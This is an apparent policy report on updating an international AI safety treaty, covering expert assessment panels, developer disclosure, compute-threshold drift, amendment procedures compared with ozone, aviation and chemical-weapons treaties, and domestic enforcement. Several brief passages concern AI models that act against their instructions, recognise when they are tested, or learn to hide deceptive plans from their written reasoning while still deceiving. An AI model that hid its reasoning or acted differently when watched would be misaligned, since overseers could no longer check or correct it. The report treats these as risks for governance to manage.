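The third body is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in November 2024, without China. The institutes compare their methods and have run joint tests, including some on AI agents. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members have no duty to act on a joint result.

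Some of these institutes test the models themselves, which brings them closer to the evidence than the report's experts. However, PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) notes that developers submit models voluntarily, and that only the United States and Britain provide this kind of evaluation. Developers cooperate partly to get a credential they can cite, so a developer that expected an unfavourable finding would have less reason to take part.

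### Evidence inside a few companies

Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies also design most of the methods for evaluating their own models' safety, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some promising techniques involve examining a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model without deeper access.

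The ozone panels had an easier task than the UN's AI panel because they could draw on compulsory national reports and measurements of the air. The AI panel may only review existing research, so if a company finds a flaw and doesn't disclose it, the panel has no research on that flaw to review.

An AI treaty could deal with this by having each party require its developers to disclose incidents and safety test results, including the bad ones, to assessors. Developers would also have to give assessors enough access to run their own tests, because a company can still influence the results by choosing what to test.

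Developers would reasonably fear that rivals might learn their methods, and governments would reasonably fear that foreign assessors might pass those methods on. TEAP's code of conduct forbids members to exploit non-public information, but its main sanction is dismissal, which would be a weak deterrent for someone who could sell the design of a leading model. Each party would need criminal penalties for leaks.

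Disclosure would also require people who can understand the material. The UN Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Parties would probably have to pool their assessors, at least at first.

### When the experts disagree

Experts disagree on whether any current safety method is adequate. The two interpretations of the Hugging Face incident show why this matters for an annex. If poor cybersecurity was the cause, governments could tighten the security requirements and leave the rest alone. But if the training methods are at fault, a developer could meet every security requirement and still build an agent that works against its instructions.

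The UN panel publishes what it calls a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. This lets it publish quickly, but readers cannot tell how many members doubt a particular finding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve reports by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. A vote would stop a few members from blocking a report, but the report should still include the number of members who disagreed.

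TEAP's duty to include minority views would be more useful here. If a third of the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it might fall, the authorities would close it without waiting for the others to agree. Under an AI treaty, a test could likewise stop being sufficient evidence of safety once a third of the assessors conclude, with written reasons, that it no longer works. This fits a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

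Assessors might object in order to hold back a foreign competitor. The treaty could require objectors to come from several countries and to publish as much of their evidence as is safe. These requirements would make bad-faith objections harder to organise but would not rule them out.

It also helps to ask experts questions that they can answer, such as whether models recognise when they are being tested. Researchers may dispute the answer, but the question is a factual one. Deciding whether a 1 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model is acceptable requires a political judgement. TEAP is not allowed to make such judgements, and an AI panel should leave them to governments too. The panel could estimate the chance of a miss and report how widely its members' estimates vary.

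### Findings that are dangerous to publish

TEAP can publish a report on better refrigerants without helping anyone do harm, but an AI assessor who explains exactly how a model's filters failed may be showing attackers how to get past them. Publishing a test's questions and answers can also ruin the test, because they may end up in the data developers use to train new models, so researchers increasingly keep their test data private.

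The usual remedy is secure access. The assessors would publish their conclusion, for instance that a certain test no longer detects deception, and put the method in a restricted annex. Cleared experts from the parties could read the annex at a secure site but not copy it. A second team from other countries should reproduce the most important results before a government has to rely on them.

Many states would still rely on findings that their own experts had not seen. Some governments would also refuse clearance to a rival's nationals, which is likely in the most important cases because the United States and China are rivals. The two countries might each have to accept the other's assessors for a short list of dangerous abilities, or agree on assessors from third countries. Either arrangement would be hard to negotiate, and the UN panel could not do all of the work because it is not allowed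 to examine military uses.

### Making governments respond

A treaty could give the assessors the power to act on their findings. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The network would not have to wait for a vote, but governments would fight harder over who sits on it, and assessors might soften a finding if they knew it would halt a company's work.

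The ozone treaty separates expert advice from government decisions, which protects the experts but lets governments leave a report unanswered. A compromise would be to require a response. After a finding that a test no longer works, the treaty council might have 30 days to vote in public on whether to replace, suspend or confirm the test, and to publish its reasons. Any party should be able to request such a finding, and the assessors should be able to make one without a request, so that the country with the most to lose cannot stop the question from being raised.

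## How long each procedure takes, and what holds in the meantime

Requiring a response to the experts within thirty days achieves little if the response then takes two years to become binding. The revision lag also includes the drafting and bargaining before a vote, which official timetables tend to leave out.

| Procedure | Shortest time the rules allow | Time it usually takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
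| Ordinary amendment | No fixed minimum, but enough states must ratify | One to ten years after adoption, plus the negotiations | HFCs: seven years of talks, then 26 months to entry into force |
| ICAO annex | About six months: three for comments, three for disapproval | About two years to adoption, then about eight months until states must apply it | Distress tracking: two years to adoption, almost eleven to application |
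| IMO tacit acceptance | 22 months under MARPOL and 24 under SOLAS, including six months' notice | 18 to 24 months after adoption, plus notice and drafting | VDES radio: about 27 months from circulation of the draft |
| Montreal adjustment | About a year: six months' notice, then normally six months after the UN notifies the parties | 13 months or more, plus the experts' assessment | CFCs: experts reported in late 1991, and the parties brought the ban forward a year later |

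An ICAO standard usually takes roughly 32 months. Compulsory periods account for only about six of those, and drafting takes most of the rest. Shorter objection periods would therefore barely help, but more staff for the expert panels might. At IMO, compulsory periods account for most of the time after a draft circulates, so governments could not speed up the process much without changing the treaties.

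Counting preparation time also changes the comparison between ordinary amendments. The HFC amendment took more than nine years including its seven years of talks, though without them it looks quick beside the amendment for ICAO's extra Council seats.

### How far a compute threshold drifts

Suppose a treaty requires a licence to train any model with more than T₀ operations. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and g is the factor by which they improve each year. If g is 3, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations this year will need 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. To go on catching models of the same capability, the threshold after t years has to be:

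T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

If the threshold stays at T₀ for the L years governments take to revise it, a developer just below it can reach a capability that would have required gᴸ times as much computation L years earlier. If g is 3, that factor is 9 for a two-year lag, about 4.3 for MARPOL's minimum of 16 months after adoption, and only 1.1 for the 30-day period for an emergency change in one draft AI agreement.

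The familiar figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of g, about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. However, this estimate rests mainly on the computation needed to run a model, whereas a treaty threshold counts the computation used to train one. The most recent overall guess for training is around 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI.

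| Lag | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 13 months (Montreal adjustment) | 2.1 | 3.3 | 12 | 69 |
| 16 months (MARPOL, after adoption) | 2.5 | 4.3 | 22 | 184 |
| 24 months (SOLAS, with notice) | 4 | 9 | 100 | 2,500 |

If the computation needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year, which is the central guess, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need to fall to about 5 × 10²³ within sixteen months to keep covering the same models. If the threshold didn't change, developers could by then train a model without a licence that would originally have needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

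Negotiators could also start from how much drift they will tolerate. If they accept drift by a factor of two, the new rule has to bind within twelve months when g is 2, about eight months when g is 3, and less than four months when g is 10. Even the Montreal adjustment, usually the quickest of the four procedures, misses all of these deadlines.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of g vary widely because companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and researchers have to guess how much capability extra computation adds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests into a single capability scale and estimated 6 a year. But it could estimate the effect of extra computation from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the result ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the family. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per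 Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, found 16 or 60 in the same data, depending on how it averaged them. Its author expects about 20 over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

The formula also assumes that g is the same for every size of model, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that better methods save more computation in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, switching from an older design to a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds for commercial models, a cap on computation would also slow the efficiency gains that undermine the cap. But the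 largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold, so applying the finding to commercial models is a large extrapolation.

Other omissions make the drift worse. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual count leaves out the large model's training. Letting a finished model work on a problem for longer can also make it more capable without extra training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments might then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

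The value of g may also change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research, starting with systems that automate coding and ending with systems that outperform top experts in every field. In its full-speed scenario, the first half of this progress takes about fifteen months and the second half about three. An amendment begun at the start of the period and taking sixteen months would become binding only two months before the end. It is very uncertain how likely such an acceleration is. Tadepalli finds that software progress alone could sustain one in 49 per cent of simulations, but warns against reading this as a probability.

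Barnett points out that if efficiency keeps improving, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. No threshold could help with that, even in a treaty that could be updated with no lag. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation can tolerate slow international standards because national regulators can act much faster. Without a vote at ICAO, a regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The directive can forbid flights until operators have corrected the condition.

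On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. The next day, China's regulator became the first to ground the aircraft, according to Reuters' *Boeing 737 MAX returns to China*.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, told other authorities on the day China acted that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or take action (FlightGlobal, *No evidence yet to warrant 737 Max grounding*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency suspended flights anyway, in an emergency directive that took effect at 19:00 UTC on 12 March (EASA, 2019). By that evening more than 40 countries had acted, but the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. FAA Reaffirms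 Safety of Boeing 737 Max as Groundings Continue*, 2019).

The FAA changed its mind on 13 March and issued an emergency order, FAA (2019), that took effect immediately. The order cited new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data on the flight path, which together suggested that the two crashes might have a shared cause.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft in one day, the EU in two and the United States in three. The FAA wanted evidence of a fault common to both crashes before it stopped flights, while the other regulators acted without it. The same dispute over the burden of proof arises with safety cases. Later reviews proved the cautious regulators right by identifying seven safety issues that had played a role in the two accidents. But every regulator could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, and none did in the 132 days before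 the second.

Lifting the order took far longer. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists software audits, test flights, public comments on the repairs, trials with airline crews and a review by experts who had no part in the original certification. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, twenty months after grounding it.

European regulators did their own review with about 20 experts and cleared the Boeing 737 MAX on 27 January 2021, issuing their own directive instead of adopting the FAA's (EASA, 2021). The physical repairs were the same, but the Europeans explicitly allowed pilots to silence a warning device that had gone off by mistake (Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return*). Chinese airlines took no new deliveries for about four years.

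An AI treaty could give each party's regulator the same power to suspend a model within days, with a duty to tell the other parties why. The developer's home regulator would have reason not to use this power, because suspending a model it had approved would mean admitting a mistake and hurting a national company. But only that regulator could stop the developer from using the model internally, so other parties should have a right to demand a prompt, written decision from it.

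### When silence approves a change

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary amendment needs a majority of all parties to vote for it, none to vote against it, and every state that voted for it to ratify it. Administrative and technical changes to most of the annexes can take a fast, simplified route that still results in the same rule for all parties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same deadlines as the nuclear test-ban treaty. The head of the OPCW, the convention's organisation, has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, its Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and parties have 90 days to object. If no party objects, the council's recommendation to approve or reject the change stands. If any party objects, the annual conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally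 takes another 180 days to bind every party.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, had used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. Novichoks were not then on Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about Novichoks when they negotiated the treaty but did not want to reveal their sources or advertise a new weapon.

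The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. The council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, 90 days later. Russia, which had submitted a rival proposal covering five groups of chemicals, objected in April. The council had not recommended the Russian proposal because its members could not agree that the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that group in September, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

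The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2020), 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. Without one state's objection, the first proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. The objection also led to broader additions, because the Russian proposal added another class of nerve agents, the carbamates.

Governments may need time to apply a change even after it binds every party. *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, one of the sponsors. That is eight months after the date the OPCW had announced for all parties.

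Novichok weapons were illegal throughout, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The missing entries affected only the duties to declare facilities and admit inspectors. That gap could still help a state hide a facility, because parties did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before June 2020. In April 2018, a month after the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated.

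UNIDIR (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the new entries solved the underlying compliance problems or only masked them for a while. The doubt is reasonable, since a longer list does little to stop a government that is willing to break the ban.

An AI treaty should copy the general ban by forbidding, in its main text, the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk. This duty would still apply while the parties argued about which test to use. A treaty that contained only a list of tests would leave some risks uncovered whenever a test stopped working.

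### If governments can't agree

Every procedure needs a default, a rule for what happens when the parties fail to decide. Drafters often give it less attention than the majorities required for a vote, although it determines which parties can delay a decision without harming their own interests.

| Default | Who gains from deadlock | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule continues | Those who prefer the old rule | A useless test stays in force |
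| The rule lapses | Those who want no rule | Nothing applies during the dispute |
| The rule tightens automatically | Those who want more restraint | The schedule may rest on a wrong forecast |

Under most treaties, the old rule stays in force while a change is pending. When governments adjourned the vote on IMO's Net-Zero Framework, the existing pollution rules continued to apply, which suited the framework's opponents. A compute threshold left unchanged becomes looser over time, because the same amount of compute can produce more capable models every month. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year (g = 10), a year of deadlock has the same effect as a vote to raise the limit tenfold.

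A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. Finke recounts that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons ran for 15 years, after which the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to extend it for five more. A time limit can make states more willing to accept rules whose effects they cannot foresee. But as the end date approaches, a state that dislikes the rules can let them lapse by refusing an extension.

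The effect reverses if a permission is what expires. Suppose each approval of a model lasts twelve months, after which the developer must use current methods to show again that the model is safe. Deadlock then stops the developer, who therefore has a strong reason to produce new evidence quickly. An AI treaty could reasonably set expiry dates for approvals and accepted tests, but not for the underlying duties.

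If an AI threshold tightens automatically, as the original CFC limits did, someone has to choose the yearly factor in advance. Suppose the treaty divides the threshold by 3 each year. If g turns out to be 10, the threshold still drifts by a factor of 11 over two years, compared with 100 for a fixed threshold. If g turns out to be 2, the threshold falls too fast, and after two years it catches models that would originally have needed less than half the computation the negotiators intended. Large developers with licences would cope with that more easily than new developers, so they might even welcome it.

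The treaty could instead tie the cuts to measurements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. This is better in principle than a guess, but current measurements are too noisy to trigger cuts without human review. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. A fixed yearly cut, which the assessors could correct within narrow limits each quarter, would probably be more dependable.

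### When a fast rule is wrong

Acting quickly is also risky, because a hurried rule can make a bad method compulsory. Suppose regulators find plans to deceive users in a model's written reasoning, and within a week they require every developer to train models not to write such plans. The models might learn to leave the plans out and deceive people anyway. Careful developers would then have to keep using a technique that destroys the best evidence of the problem until governments repealed the rule.

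A mistake stays in force until the next revision is complete. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention listed one Novichok as a single compound, although they listed two other groups as whole families. Costanzi and Koblentz call this a dangerous loophole, since somebody could develop a closely related compound that the schedule doesn't cover. Fixing it would mean repeating the procedure, which took 600 days the first time.

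The 737 MAX orders avoided this problem because they decided only whether the aircraft could fly. Regulators made that decision in days and then spent twenty months choosing the repairs. An AI treaty could divide powers in the same way. The fast procedure could suspend a model, an approval or a test, but prescribing a new training method would require the slower procedure.

A suspension can also be mistaken, which would harm hospitals or businesses that depend on the model. If the suspension expired automatically, the developer could wait it out, but without a review date, a nervous regulator might never lift it. The agreement could require the regulator to publish its evidence and decide again every month, with the suspension in force until the regulator finds the model safe to use. This would sometimes keep a harmless model off the market for several months, but the regulator can correct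 that mistake later, whereas it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model.

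## Consent: what states and their courts accept

Most fast procedures in existing treaties save time by skipping ratification, so a treaty body that could replace an AI test within thirty days would be making rules that no parliament had approved. Lawyers disagree about whether states have consented to such rules. National courts may also decline to enforce them, even when the government accepts them.

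### Agreeing in advance to unknown rules

The usual defence is that states agreed to the procedure when they joined the treaty. Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007) takes a version of this argument from the law professor Oona Hathaway, who explains it without necessarily endorsing it. In this version, a state may not foresee each decision, but it has deliberately joined a process that it must know will change its obligations. Scott's *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* concludes that the innovations in environmental treaties do not depart significantly from the principle of consent, but also asks whether they should.

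Helfer is not persuaded. He calls lawmaking "nonconsensual" if it binds a member state that has not ratified or otherwise actively accepted the new obligation. This includes amendments that bind a state because it stayed silent. He objects mainly on practical grounds, because no world police force exists to stop a government from remaining in a treaty and disobeying a rule it dislikes. The more burdensome the rule becomes, the more likely the government is to disobey it, whatever an earlier government signed. Helfer also cites the lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction".

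Helfer describes the choice as a trade-off between two deficits. Ordinary treaties have a participation deficit because states whose participation matters can stay out. Binding those states without their consent formally removes this deficit but may worsen the compliance deficit, because reluctant states are more likely to break the rules.

His most striking example is from counter-terrorism. In September 2001 only four states had ratified a UN convention against the financing of terrorism, and it was not yet in force. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the 15 members of the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which made the convention's main provisions binding on all 191 UN members. The Council also set up a committee to monitor compliance, which the convention had not done.

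Helfer thinks counterterrorism rules imposed without states' consent could work, because a state gains from acting against terrorists if others do too, and the most careless state can undermine everyone's efforts. Pollution is harder, because each state is better off if the others cut emissions and it does not. For problems like this, rules imposed without consent need other support, such as pressure from powerful countries or benefits reserved for members.

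AI safety has elements of both problems. Most governments would probably obey a majority decision to replace an outdated test. A lower cap on training is closer to the pollution case, because a government might gain a military or commercial lead by ignoring it. A treaty body could therefore have broad power over test protocols and much less over limits on capability, at least until inspectors can detect cheating.

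### Conferences of the parties as legislatures

Many environmental treaties give their updating powers to a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all member states. Jutta Brunnée, an international lawyer whom Helfer quotes, has described these meetings as becoming "issue-specific equivalents of global legislatures". She defends them by arguing that conventional lawmaking is too slow for a deteriorating environment. States may have to act before they agree how serious a problem is, so they start with a treaty that requires little of them and add stricter commitments as the science improves.

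Brunnée also finds, much as Bélanger and Morin did, that states rarely give up control altogether. Even changes that need no ratification usually require consensus. Helfer concludes that the conferences' powers have worked where governments already agreed on the need to act, and that nobody has tested them on a fundamental disagreement.

A conference can also change obligations by interpreting the treaty. A 1985 protocol on air pollution in Europe and North America required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993, but had no express rule for the years after that. The treaty's executive body later adopted a "common understanding" that emissions had to stay at or below the reduced level. Fitzmaurice cites this reading and a similar one on nitrogen oxides, which together had serious consequences for some states that the body then found in breach. The sulphur reading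 was sensible, since a cut that lasted only a year would have been pointless. But Fitzmaurice warns that interpretation and amendment can be almost impossible to tell apart.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a treaty forbids the "release" of a dangerous model, and the council decides that "release" includes letting the developer's own staff use the model. The decision might be wise, but it would bring every leading laboratory's internal work under the treaty without an amendment. Negotiators should therefore state who may interpret the main terms and by what majority.

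A treaty should expressly state any power to make binding rules. The 2003 tobacco control convention lets its parties take "the decisions necessary to promote its effective implementation". Fitzmaurice reports that another scholar, Lukasz Gruszczynski, argues this general clause gives them no power to bind a state that votes against a decision. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol expressly makes adjustments binding on every party.

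### The objection from parliaments

Curtis Bradley, an American law professor, approaches the subject through the US Constitution, which requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In 2006 he wrote a paper on treaty amendments that take effect without ratification. According to Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), he describes such amendments as a delegation of the government's treaty-making power. The Senate approves one text, and an international body may later replace part of it.

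One remedy is to treat new international rules as "non-self-executing", meaning that American courts will not apply them until Congress has legislated. Bradley acknowledges that this does not solve every delegation problem. The United States may still owe other countries a duty that the Senate never considered. He does not object to every transfer of authority, and sees no constitutional problem of this kind in joining the International Criminal Court. Bradley (2017) argues more broadly, in *The President, Congress, and Shared Authority Over International Accords*, that Congress's role in international agreements has diminished and needs strengthening.

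Other countries have the same difficulty. Besson, a Swiss-based law professor, argues on democratic grounds that state consent should be required. The argument is weaker for governments that do not represent their people, but it is persuasive where an elected parliament would have rejected the rule. For AI, sending each proposed update to parliaments and governments at the same time would partly address the problem, because parliaments could at least instruct their ministers before the vote. A thirty-day procedure would leave little time for this, which is another reason to limit that procedure to suspensions and replacement tests.

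### How an update becomes domestic law

An update that binds a state internationally may still have no effect on the companies inside it. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions bind individuals directly once the government has published them, if their content is suitable for that. This is the quickest way for an update to reach companies, but it works only if the rule is precise enough to apply without further legislation.

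The United States mostly relies on statutes that authorise an agency to follow international changes. When Congress put the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt and amendments that have entered into force. It also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write faster schedules, after public comment, if the parties sped up a phase-out. The definition is a dynamic reference, which Congress can enact even though federal agencies may not write one into their own regulations.

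Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, a farm fumigant. After the parties agreed in 1997 to end most uses in developed countries by 2005, Congress told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties had later chosen an earlier date, the EPA could not have adopted it under this provision.

The United States limited HFCs by the slowest route, a new act of Congress. In December 2020, four years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, Congress passed a law to phase HFCs down. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, so American companies had binding limits before the United States joined it.

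China combines a formal procedure for treaties with broad powers for its ministries. Under its 1990 law on concluding treaties, an amendment needs the same kind of approval as the original treaty, which for the most important treaties comes from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The constitution does not specify the rank of treaties in domestic law, so their effect depends largely on the legislation for each subject. A 2010 regulation on ozone-depleting substances lets the environment ministry and other departments revise the list of controlled chemicals and set production quotas. They added HFCs to the list in 2021, the year China accepted the Kigali Amendment.

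China could probably apply a new AI test quickly in the same way, if its legislature or cabinet had first authorised a ministry to do so. Other parties might find it harder to check whether the ministry had applied the test properly. Chinese courts cannot strike down a national regulation, while in the United States an environmental group can sue the EPA and force it to defend its reasoning in public. International inspectors would therefore matter more in China.

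### The methyl bromide case

The leading American judgment on updates without ratification is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned exemptions for "critical uses" of methyl bromide after the ban took effect in 2005.

The United States asked the protocol's parties for about 10,000 tonnes, for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and called an extraordinary meeting. In March 2004 they agreed to 8,942 tonnes for American critical uses, of which 7,659 could come from new production and imports and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that governments should take available stocks into account and apply earlier criteria, which allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their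 need.

The EPA issued its rule in December 2004, nine months after the parties' decision. It authorised the full amount of new production, did not disclose the size of the national stockpile and let non-critical users draw on it. The stockpile appeared from the record to be at least as large as the whole year's critical-use allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

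The court first dismissed the case because it thought the risk to the group's members was too small to give the group standing to sue. On rehearing, it accepted that two to four of the nearly half a million members could be expected to develop skin cancer, which was enough for standing. But it ruled against the group on the merits, holding that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them.

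The judges' reasoning was partly constitutional. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges avoided that problem by reading the protocol as creating a continuing political commitment. They wrote that if the United States made a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and officials later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed.

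The court also relied on the protocol's wording, which allows uses that the parties "agree" are critical but contains no conditions for the exemption. The judges called this an "agreement to agree" and concluded that the later decisions filled gaps in the protocol rather than interpreting it. They added that the parties had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States, which suggested that other governments also expected to settle such matters by negotiation.

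Both sides accepted that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether adjustments are enforceable. Its constitutional concern seems to apply to adjustments too, since they change American obligations without a new Senate vote. But Congress had expressly included adjustments in the Clean Air Act, and the Senate had approved a treaty that sets out the adjustment procedure in detail. A later court could reasonably decide that this was enough to make adjustments enforceable.

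The constitutional comments may also carry less weight than the ruling. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), describes them as dicta, remarks not needed to decide the case. In a concurring opinion, Judge Edwards called the holding "precise and limited" and said it did not settle whether the judgments of international tribunals bind American courts. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questions whether the treaty parties' decisions are only political commitments. A decision could bind the United States towards other countries even if no American court will enforce it.

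Under this judgment, an AI treaty clause that required developers to use "such tests as the Council may approve" would look much like an agreement to agree. If the council approved a stricter test and the American regulator ignored it, a court might refuse to intervene. To reduce this risk, the treaty should set out the criteria for an acceptable test and make the council's decisions expressly binding. Congress would also have to name those decisions in the law that implements the treaty, as it named adjustments in 1990.

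### The American opt-out from the health regulations

The International Health Regulations require states to report and respond to outbreaks that could spread abroad. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), changes to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. This is a form of tacit acceptance in which a rejection exempts only the state that makes it, so no number of rejections can block the changes for other members.

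Governments adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and covered access to medical products, finance for poorer countries, and national authorities to carry out the rules. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them.

The United States had taken part in the negotiations under President Biden, but President Trump took office before the deadline. On 18 July 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States was rejecting the amendments. They objected that the terms were vague, that the public had been given too little say, and that the amendments would increase the WHO's influence over national health policy. They also warned of lockdowns, travel restrictions and pressure to adopt digital health documents. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus,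 replied that the amendments gave the organisation no power to order such measures. The regulations define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding, so the warning about lockdowns was at least greatly overstated. The complaint about vague terms was better founded, since governments had deliberately left several of the new duties loose.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states. The United States opted out, so the earlier version remained the relevant text there. Several other governments, including Italy's, also opted out. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had a later timetable because they had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the period for objections from eighteen months to ten.

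The delay between adoption and entry into force had left time for an American election. A faster procedure would have bound the United States before the new government took office, but that government might then have ignored the amendments or withdrawn from the regulations. The opt-out at least let the other states go ahead with the amendments.

### Vetoes, narrow mandates and exits

Governments usually demand some protection before they accept a strong power to update rules, and in security matters they demand more. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, some amendments bind all members once three fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, accept them. The United States has more than 15 per cent of the votes, so it can block any such amendment on its own.

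Arms control follows the same pattern. Bélanger and Morin point out that an amendment to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere can bind a state that did not accept it, but that the "Original Parties", the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, can each veto any amendment. These were the states that the treaty was mainly meant to restrain.

Bélanger and Morin also measured how unequal the parties to environmental treaties are. They took the richest party's share of all the parties' combined economic output and subtracted the share it would have if all were equal:

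asymmetry = richest party's share − 1/*n*

where *n* is the number of parties. The median was 0.30 for treaties with no amendment procedure and 0.23 for treaties with one. Treaties with the strictest vetoes had a median of 0.20, the highest of the four types of procedure, and a quarter of them scored above 0.51. If one applied the formula to computing power, a treaty of twenty states in which the United States had half the total would score 0.45. This does not prove that the United States would insist on a veto, but treaties among such unequal parties seldom do without one.

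A narrow mandate also protects states. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, an amendment that two thirds of the parties have ratified binds the rest only if it creates no new obligations. States can safely accept this power, but it is not very useful. An AI council that could only replace tests with others "of equivalent strictness" would have a similar problem, since a test that is better at catching deceptive models will be stricter in practice.

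States can also protect themselves by leaving a treaty. Under the general law of treaties, a party usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the others agree, so cautious governments insist on one. Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement and places this at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and a co-author analysed, so most of them require longer notice.

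Finke bases the four-month notice period on construction times. The fastest build of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so if a state outside the agreement started one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. But the same clause would let a member avoid an unwelcome update. If the council adopted a stricter rule that took effect after six months, a state that gave notice on the day of the vote would leave two months before the rule applied. If the rule took effect after thirty days, that state would have to obey it for about three months.

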